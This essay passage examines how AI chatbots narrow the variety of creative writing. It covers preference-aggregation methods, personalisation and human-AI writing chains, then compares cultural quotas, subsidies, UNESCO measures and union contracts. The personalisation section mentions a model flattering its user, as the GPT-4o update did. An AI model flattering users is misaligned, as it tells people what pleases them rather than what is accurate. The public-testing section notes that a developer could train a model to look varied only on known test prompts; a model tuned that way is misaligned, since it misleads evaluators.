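The method depends on comparing scores between groups, which is hard. In the earlier example, information about Pell Grants is a slight nuisance to well-off students and very valuable to poor ones. If both groups score zero without the information, including it lowers well-off students' score to −1, so MaxMin leaves it out. If poor students instead score −20 without it, because they are missing something they need, MaxMin includes it. Raters' choices between pairs of answers can't show which starting score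 is right, because adding 20 points to all of a group's scores wouldn't change any of its choices.

Small groups, which most need protection, pose another problem. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin served a minority worse as its share of the population fell, probably because the group's reward model had too few examples to learn from.

A model can also serve every group without writing varied stories. Suppose one group gives the rescue 10 and the logbook 2, and the other group does the reverse. Writing each story half the time gives both groups an average of 6. If both groups would give 7 to a conventional story with a few log entries in it, MaxMin would make the model write that story every time.

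Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat MaxMin as a special case of a rule that maximises total benefit while limiting how much any person or group can lose. They also analyse random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. Under their assumptions, nobody can gain by lying about what they want, and a single model can produce the same average result as the random draw.

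Maura-Rivero and colleagues, all four of whom list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, prefer maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other set of probabilities would beat it in a majority vote. For the five voters choosing colours, it picks blue every time, correcting RLHF's bias towards the compromise, red. For Ana, Bob and Carla, who had no overall favourite, it gives each colour a third of the answers. But it mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others, so a minority outvoted by a clear majority still never gets its preferred answer.

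The logbook's share of the stories depends heavily on the method. The table gives that share if 30% of raters prefer the logbook, 70% prefer the rescue, and both start out equally likely.

| Method | Share of stories that are the logbook |
|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0% |
| Ordinary preference tuning, β = 0.1 | 0.02% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 30% |
| Random dictatorship | 30% |
| MARA, if both stories count as good | 50% |
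| MaxMin-RLHF, if both groups have as much to lose and no compromise is available | 50% |

I find the 30% results the easiest to defend for fiction, because they keep a minority taste in circulation roughly in proportion to how many people share it. But any method that mixes stories without knowing who is asking gives fewer people their favourite.

### A model for each user

Personalisation avoids that sacrifice. If a chatbot knew which story each user liked best, it could give all of them their favourite, and the logbook would still make up 30% of what it wrote. Stories would still vary from person to person, even if each person always got the same kind.

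Personalisation would preserve variety only if the system could tell people apart. A company that sorted its users into ten types might end up with ten versions of Komar and Melamid's blue lake. Personalisation could also change only the parts of a story that users mention, so that a horror fan and a romance fan each get a keeper named Elias. Researchers don't seem to have measured whether personalised models keep different people's writing varied, so the arguments for and against personalisation are both speculative for now.

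The harm to each user is easier to predict. Someone who has approved of ten hopeful endings will probably get an eleventh, and has no way to discover a taste for logbooks. On political questions, the same process could hide opposing views from people who would have found them persuasive. A model trained on one person's approval could also flatter that person, as the GPT-4o update did with its users, because it has even more opportunity to learn what that person likes to hear. A tailored model could occasionally offer an unfamiliar answer, but its approval ratings would probably fall at first.

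Personalisation therefore protects variety across readers better than variety in what each person reads. Variety across readers matters more for culture as a whole, but the two are connected, because people who never read unfamiliar work are less likely to write any.

### Two assistants, or a human plan

Some of the sameness comes from how people divide the work with a model. In the essay experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, one group had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and another had both, in different roles. For a creative piece, one assistant commented on imagination and voice while the other commented on structure. Neither was supposed to write the essay, and each message was limited to 50 words.

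The average similarity of ideas was 0.735 among people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Both kinds of help improved the essays by similar amounts. The difference between one assistant and two fell just short of statistical significance, and people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. The experiment also changed the number of assistants, the mix of models and the roles together, so any benefit of two assistants might come from using different models or from more specific advice.

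Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested where in the writing process a person makes the most difference. Each story went through a chain of steps, from a plan to a draft to two rounds of review and revision. In some chains, different people did all the steps, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 for creativity on average and the all-human stories 4.35. But the all-AI stories were more alike, with an average distance between stories of 0.19, against 0.53 for the all-human ones.

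The researchers then gave one job in an AI chain to people:

| Job done by people | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Writing the draft | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 0.214 |
| Revising | 0.401 |

Human revision added the most variety, partly because no model rewrote the text afterwards. It also produced the lowest average creativity rating, 4.54, though creativity ratings didn't differ significantly, in the statistical sense, among these four arrangements. Li and colleagues favour human planning, which added nearly as much variety and kept ratings near those of the all-AI chains. GPT-4 Turbo mostly paraphrased and elaborated when it revised, so the human plot remained. People who wrote a draft from an AI plan had less influence, and later AI revisions removed more of the variety they had added.

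This fits Doshi and Hauser's finding that stories were more alike when GPT-4 supplied the ideas and people did the writing. A writer who wants help without losing much originality should probably decide what the story is about before using a chatbot. The exact figures may not hold for newer models, since GPT-4 Turbo is old and the researchers ran it at a temperature of 0.5, which limits variety. They also used only four story prompts.

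### When variety is unwanted

These remedies should not change a chatbot's answer to a question with only one correct answer, such as the capital of France. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, by researchers at Meta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts requests into eight types according to what should vary between answers.

| Type of request | Example | What should vary |
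|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The number |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopaedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
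| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

The researchers had models identify the type of request first, then added an instruction about what to vary. For a mathematics problem, they told the model to use different methods and that only one answer is correct. This increased variety where people would want it and kept answers consistent elsewhere. Any user could write such an instruction, and a company could add it automatically.

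Twenty-two people judged whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different, to test whether the eight types match what people notice. Overall, AI judges that used the types had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with people's judgements, compared with 0.78 for embeddings. For creative writing, Claude's correlation was 0.87, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's were 0.74 and 0.67, below the 0.79 for embeddings. With only 15 pairs of creative answers, these differences could easily be due to chance, but a company shouldn't assume that an AI judge can recognise a new plot.

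Variety can also help with questions that have one correct answer, if software compares several attempts. On school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers from each model. This raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, to about 80%, but barely helped the Think model, whose answers were nearly all the same. The Think model still did better, scoring 93% on a single attempt. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because the models kept repeating the misconception.

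## What could publishers, studios and governments do?

AI companies are generally free to ignore these methods, and a company whose users seem satisfied has little reason to adopt them. Governments faced a similar problem with cinemas and broadcasters, and many responded by requiring a minimum share of domestic work. *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026), a report by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, found that 80% of reporting countries had domestic content rules for audiovisual media in 2021–24, up from 68% in 2017–20.

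### A share of the catalogue

The European Union extended the idea to streaming in 2018. Its Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires on-demand services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and to give those works prominence. ERGA (2021), the group of European media regulators, treats prominence as integral to the rule, since including a film achieves nothing if nobody comes across it.

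The share of European titles in a catalogue is easy to count, but a service can raise it without adding any. Advanced Television's *Netflix Euro content tops 30%* reported that Netflix could reach 30% in the UK either by adding 408 European titles or by removing 953 non-European ones. A cheap documentary that nobody watches also raises the share as much as an expensive drama.

European films and series make up 46% of the different titles on offer in the EU, according to a European Audiovisual Observatory study covered in Advanced Television's *Study* (2026). They make up only 32% of "presences", which count a title once for every catalogue that carries it. American works make up 33% of titles but nearly half of presences. So Europe produces many different works, but each tends to appear in fewer catalogues than an American one. The study doesn't measure viewing, which could be even more lopsided.

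Companies in Spain responded differently to the same 30% quota. Domestic services such as RTVE Play, which needed the quota least, often went far beyond it, some of them above 90%. Many also met Spain's requirements for works in languages such as Catalan, Basque and Galician. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Netflix, Disney+, Prime Video and HBO Max nominally met the quota but made limited efforts on prominence. ERGA's 2020 survey of 20 member states found no single method for ensuring prominence, and found that several countries had not fully written the directive into national law (ERGA, 2024).

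Some countries go further and make streaming services invest part of their turnover in local work. Advanced Television's *AVMSD Directive* (2025) cites figures from the research firm Ampere Analysis, publicised by France's film agency, the CNC. Between 2020 and 2024, global platforms' European works grew by 146% in countries that had implemented the directive and by 73% elsewhere. For fiction, growth was 140% and 1% respectively. "Implemented" probably means that a country had adopted an investment rule, because the article's headline mentions 14 countries and the 30% share applies across the EU.

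That is the best evidence here that regulation increased supply, though countries that adopt such rules may have had stronger film industries to begin with. ACT (2023), a study for Europe's commercial broadcasters, found no clear correlation between extra local-content rules and better investment. The CNC supports the rules and ACT's members have to comply with them, so both have an interest in the answer. Netflix has also challenged one national scheme in court. According to UKCCD, a British coalition for cultural diversity, the judges asked the EU Court of Justice to consider, among other things, the scheme's refusal to count purchases of distribution rights as investment. If these purchases counted, a service could meet its obligation with films that already exist.

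The nearest thing a chatbot has to a streaming service's catalogue is everything it can write on request. Most chatbots would easily meet a quota on that, since they will write a story about a Basque fisherman for anyone who asks. The equivalent of prominence is what a chatbot writes by default, and most of the narrowing happens there. But a quota on defaults would require a regulator to decide what a model should write when someone asks only for "a story", which is far more intrusive than telling a streaming service to stock more European films.

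### Korea halves its quota

South Korea's screen quota required each cinema to show Korean films on at least 146 days a year until July 1, 2006, when the government cut the number to 73. The quota had been an obstacle to a trade agreement with the United States, according to HanCinema's *Screen Quota Cut in Effect July 1st*, and the director Park Chan-wook and the actor Choi Min-sik protested against the cut at international film festivals.

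Korean films' share of admissions then rose from 57.8% in 2005 to 63.8% in 2006, while Hollywood's fell to 30.8%, according to HanCinema's *Korean films take 60% share*. But the lower quota applied to only half of 2006, and the average audience for a Korean film was smaller in the three years after the cut than in the three years before.

The timing makes it hard to tell how much effect the quota had. It required cinemas to show Korean films on 146 days a year, or 40% of the time, and Korean films were already selling 58% of tickets, so many cinemas would probably have met it anyway. It could have mattered more when Korean films were less popular. Parc (2016) doubts this, pointing out that requiring cinemas to show a film doesn't mean people will watch it. Parc (2018), in *Evaluating the effects of protectionism on the film industry*, credits business strategies for the industry's growth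 instead.

An older Korean rule is a clearer warning. From the early 1960s until 1986, Korea limited film imports and let companies earn the right to import a profitable foreign film by making Korean ones. This encouraged them to make the Korean films as cheaply as possible. Parc concludes that the system strongly encouraged bad films and led cinemas to avoid showing Korean work, the opposite of what the government wanted.

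*The impacts of screen quota in the screen industry*, a Korean study from 2009, objects that the screen quota also limited consumers' choice and cinema owners' use of their property. A streaming service can add a European film without dropping an American one, but a cinema screen can show only one film at a time. A chatbot asked for one story can likewise give only one, so a quota on its stories would give some people a story about a lighthouse logbook when they wanted one about a rescue.

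### Paying for what the market leaves out

Public money can support a neglected kind of work without forcing it on anyone. In Steiner's model of television, viewers who wanted type C programmes got none until about 32 channels were competing, but a government could pay for one.

Parc finds that Korea's film industry began to succeed in the early 1990s, but that subsidies were barely noticeable until late in that decade, so Korea's experience doesn't show that subsidies build a successful film industry. But ticket sales are a poor way to judge subsidies for experimental films or films in languages with few speakers, which need support when few people will buy tickets.

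South African broadcasting has a more targeted policy. UNESCO reports that half of the annual budget goes to independently made programmes in African languages that broadcasters used to neglect, and from regions outside the main cities. This directly changes which languages people can hear on air, but we can't tell from the budget share how many people watch, or whether the programmes differ in anything besides language.

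Colombia's incentives are much less selective. The country offers a 40% cash rebate on audiovisual services and a 35% transferable tax credit, which helped attract Netflix, Amazon and series such as *Narcos*. UNESCO credits these measures with more than $499 million in investment and thousands of jobs, but warns that dependence on global platforms can push out independent producers and homogenise content. A general production subsidy will mostly pay for more of what companies already wanted to make.

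A publisher could reserve a full marketing budget for five of every hundred books, choosing them by lottery from those that editors love but that have weak comp titles. It would probably lose money on most of them, though publishers already fail to profit from about two-thirds of their books. It would also learn how such books sell when readers hear about them. A studio could do the same with a few mid-budget originals, though this would cost much more. These ideas are untested, and a few good sellers among the chosen books wouldn't show that the rest deserved the money.

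### Public models

Governments could fund AI models, or the data that other models need, much as they fund films. Singapore, for example, has funded SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. Narrowing some gaps between languages seems to take little data, since Tülu 2 improved in most languages when a fairly small share of its training data was non-English. It got worse in Bengali, for which it had almost no data.

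Public-spirited ownership isn't enough to preserve variety, however. A non-profit develops Olmo, yet Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in post-training, which used examples that companies' models had written. A government that fine-tuned its national model on ChatGPT's answers, translated into Bengali, could end up with a model that writes the same stories about Elias and his lighthouse.

Publishers, studios and governments could pay people to write examples for training models. APC, an internet-rights network, argues that AI developers depend on data scraped from local cultural work but rarely reinvest in the communities that produce it. Libraries could supply more text where rights holders agree. Latvia's National Library, for instance, has assembled 3.8 million digitised books, films and other items from more than 500 institutions.

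Regional models may reduce the pull towards American habits. But even a national model would favour the tastes of its country's majority, so these models still need some way to keep minority tastes in circulation.

### Would more AI companies help?

The evidence on ownership is mixed. Judge Pan's ruling against Penguin Random House shows that blocking a merger can protect authors' pay, while mergers in radio show that fewer owners don't necessarily offer fewer formats. For AI, the effect of ownership depends on what the companies are competing for.

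Suppose 70% of people want the rescue, 30% want the logbook, and everyone uses a chatbot that writes their favourite. Two chatbots that write only the rescue get 35% of users each. If a third company also wrote the rescue, it would get about 23%, but it would get 30% with the logbook, so it has a reason to write the logbook instead.

Now suppose the companies compete on a public ranking based on head-to-head votes, such as Chatbot Arena's. The logbook chatbot loses 70% of its contests against any rescue chatbot, however many rescue chatbots there are. A company that cares only about its rank should therefore always build a chatbot that writes the rescue. This kind of ranking is worse for variety than Steiner's television market, where crowding eventually made it profitable to serve a different audience.

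Real companies want both users and a high rank, and most people probably don't choose a chatbot for its short stories. Still, the calculation suggests that an eleventh developer would add little variety if it trained on the same kinds of examples and competed for the same votes. The similarity among existing companies' models also suggests this. Competition authorities could have other good reasons to act, such as prices or a dominant platform's power over creators.

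The people who run model rankings could do more to reduce sameness without any new law. They could publish separate rankings for voters with different tastes, so that a model loved by 30% of people would come first in at least one of them. They could also show voters five stories from each model instead of one, so that voters could notice if all five had the same plot.

### What UNESCO has agreed

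UNESCO's 2005 Convention on the diversity of cultural expressions affirms the right of states to adopt policies such as quotas and subsidies. It has 160 member countries plus the European Union, but it predates generative AI. In 2025 the parties noted that existing rules were inadequate for the challenges of generative AI, according to UNESCO's 2026 report, as quoted in Creatives Unite's *AI set to slash creators’ revenues by up to 24% by 2028*. According to the same report, only one of 148 AI laws worldwide has culture at its core.

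An expert group convened by UNESCO addressed homogenisation in September 2025. *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*, a summary by the European museum network NEMO, lists countering "algorithmic homogenisation" among the aims of the group's report. The group asked governments to include culture in their national AI strategies and to teach people more about AI, though neither step would by itself change what a model writes.

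In February 2026 the Convention's committee agreed to recommend an additional protocol for the digital environment. CDCE, a Canadian coalition of cultural organisations, described the support as near-unanimous. The full conference of member countries, which next meets in 2027, still has to adopt the protocol.

The committee also gave itself more time to revise its guidelines on digital culture. IFCCD, an international federation of cultural coalitions, had expressed serious reservations about recognising a "right to use AI" in the name of artistic freedom, and it wanted stronger copyright protection. Copyright can increase or reduce variety. Authors who get paid for training data can afford to keep writing, but a model that can't learn from recent novels may write blander prose. Trained writers liked GPT-4o's imitations much more after it had learned from authors' complete works.

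### Testing models in public

Governments could start with measurement, which costs much less than building a model. Parikh's one-word census needed only 768 short answers from each model. A public body could run a similar census on every major model release and also test full stories.

Since 2018, South Korea's broadcasting regulator has run Mediastat, a public website with statistics on viewing habits and competition, as part of a legal commitment to protect diversity of opinion. A similar test of diversity in AI models' output would have to keep its prompts secret. A developer who knew them could train a model to vary its answers to those prompts, such as by naming more kinds of tree, without varying anything else, such as the names of characters in its stories. The test would also need answers from people in several countries for comparison, and would have to correct for the length of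 the texts.

Publishing results may not change much. The Global Media Monitoring Project has measured women's share of the subjects and sources in news stories every five years since 1995. That share rose from 17% to 26% over 30 years, but by only two points after 2010. A government would have more influence as a customer. An education ministry buying a writing assistant for every school could refuse one that gave a whole class the same plot.

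### The writers' and actors' contracts

Hollywood's unions have negotiated the most concrete limits on AI. According to the WGA, the American screenwriters' union, its contract for May 2026 to May 2030 keeps the protections it won in 2023. Companies can't require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the company consents. The new contract also requires a company to notify the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative model. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, but the contract doesn't give writers a veto.

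The actors' contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, covers "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real performers but aren't recognisable as any particular one. Producers say they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). They must show that value relative to a digital replica of a real actor. They must also notify the union and bargain, and an arbitrator can award damages greater than what a human actor would have earned.

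More than 90% of the votes cast in June favoured the actors' union's four-year contract with studios and streamers, though only about 19% of eligible members voted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). The union's chief negotiator said the rules would make synthetics "remain the exception" (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). Whether they do will depend on how arbitrators interpret "significant additional value". The union also reached a tentative deal with Netflix in November on their separate contract (Fuster, *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*, 2026).

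These terms protect jobs and pay, and any effect on variety is a side benefit. That benefit could be real, because stories planned by people and drafted by a model were nearly twice as varied as all-AI stories in Li and colleagues' experiment. But a screenwriter can still choose to ask a chatbot for the plot, and a studio can comply with every clause while it keeps making sequels. The actors' rule on training licences also covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies, so a studio that trained its own model on its own films would seem to fall outside it.

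### Who decides which diversity counts

Any quota or test has to define variety, and the definition will leave some of it out. Under the EU's rule, a German copy of an American police drama counts towards the 30%, but a Nigerian film doesn't, just as a Hollywood film doesn't. ACT notes that some people want to narrow the definition of a European work, which would favour a different set of producers. Defining variety is even harder for a chatbot, because one official might care about languages, another about political views and a third about experimental plots, and a model could improve on one while getting worse on the others.

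Rules that control content more directly pose a greater risk to free expression. Funding Bengali writers leaves everyone else free to write what they like, but telling a company which views its chatbot must express gives the government a power it could later use against its critics. UNESCO cites Freedom House's finding that 2024 was the 19th consecutive year of declining freedom worldwide, so a rule that seems harmless under one government may not be under the next. Public tests are safer in this respect, provided the results don't lead to penalties for particular opinions.

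A company can also satisfy a rule about representation with token references. Models prompted to answer as members of a group already tend to give them all much the same opinion, and a quota could encourage more of this output. Komar and Melamid's picture for Kenya included Mount Kilimanjaro but was still an idealised blue landscape. A test that counted local references would give it full marks. Judges from the group might be stricter, particularly if they read 20 of a model's stories together and could check whether the characters had more in common than their nationality.
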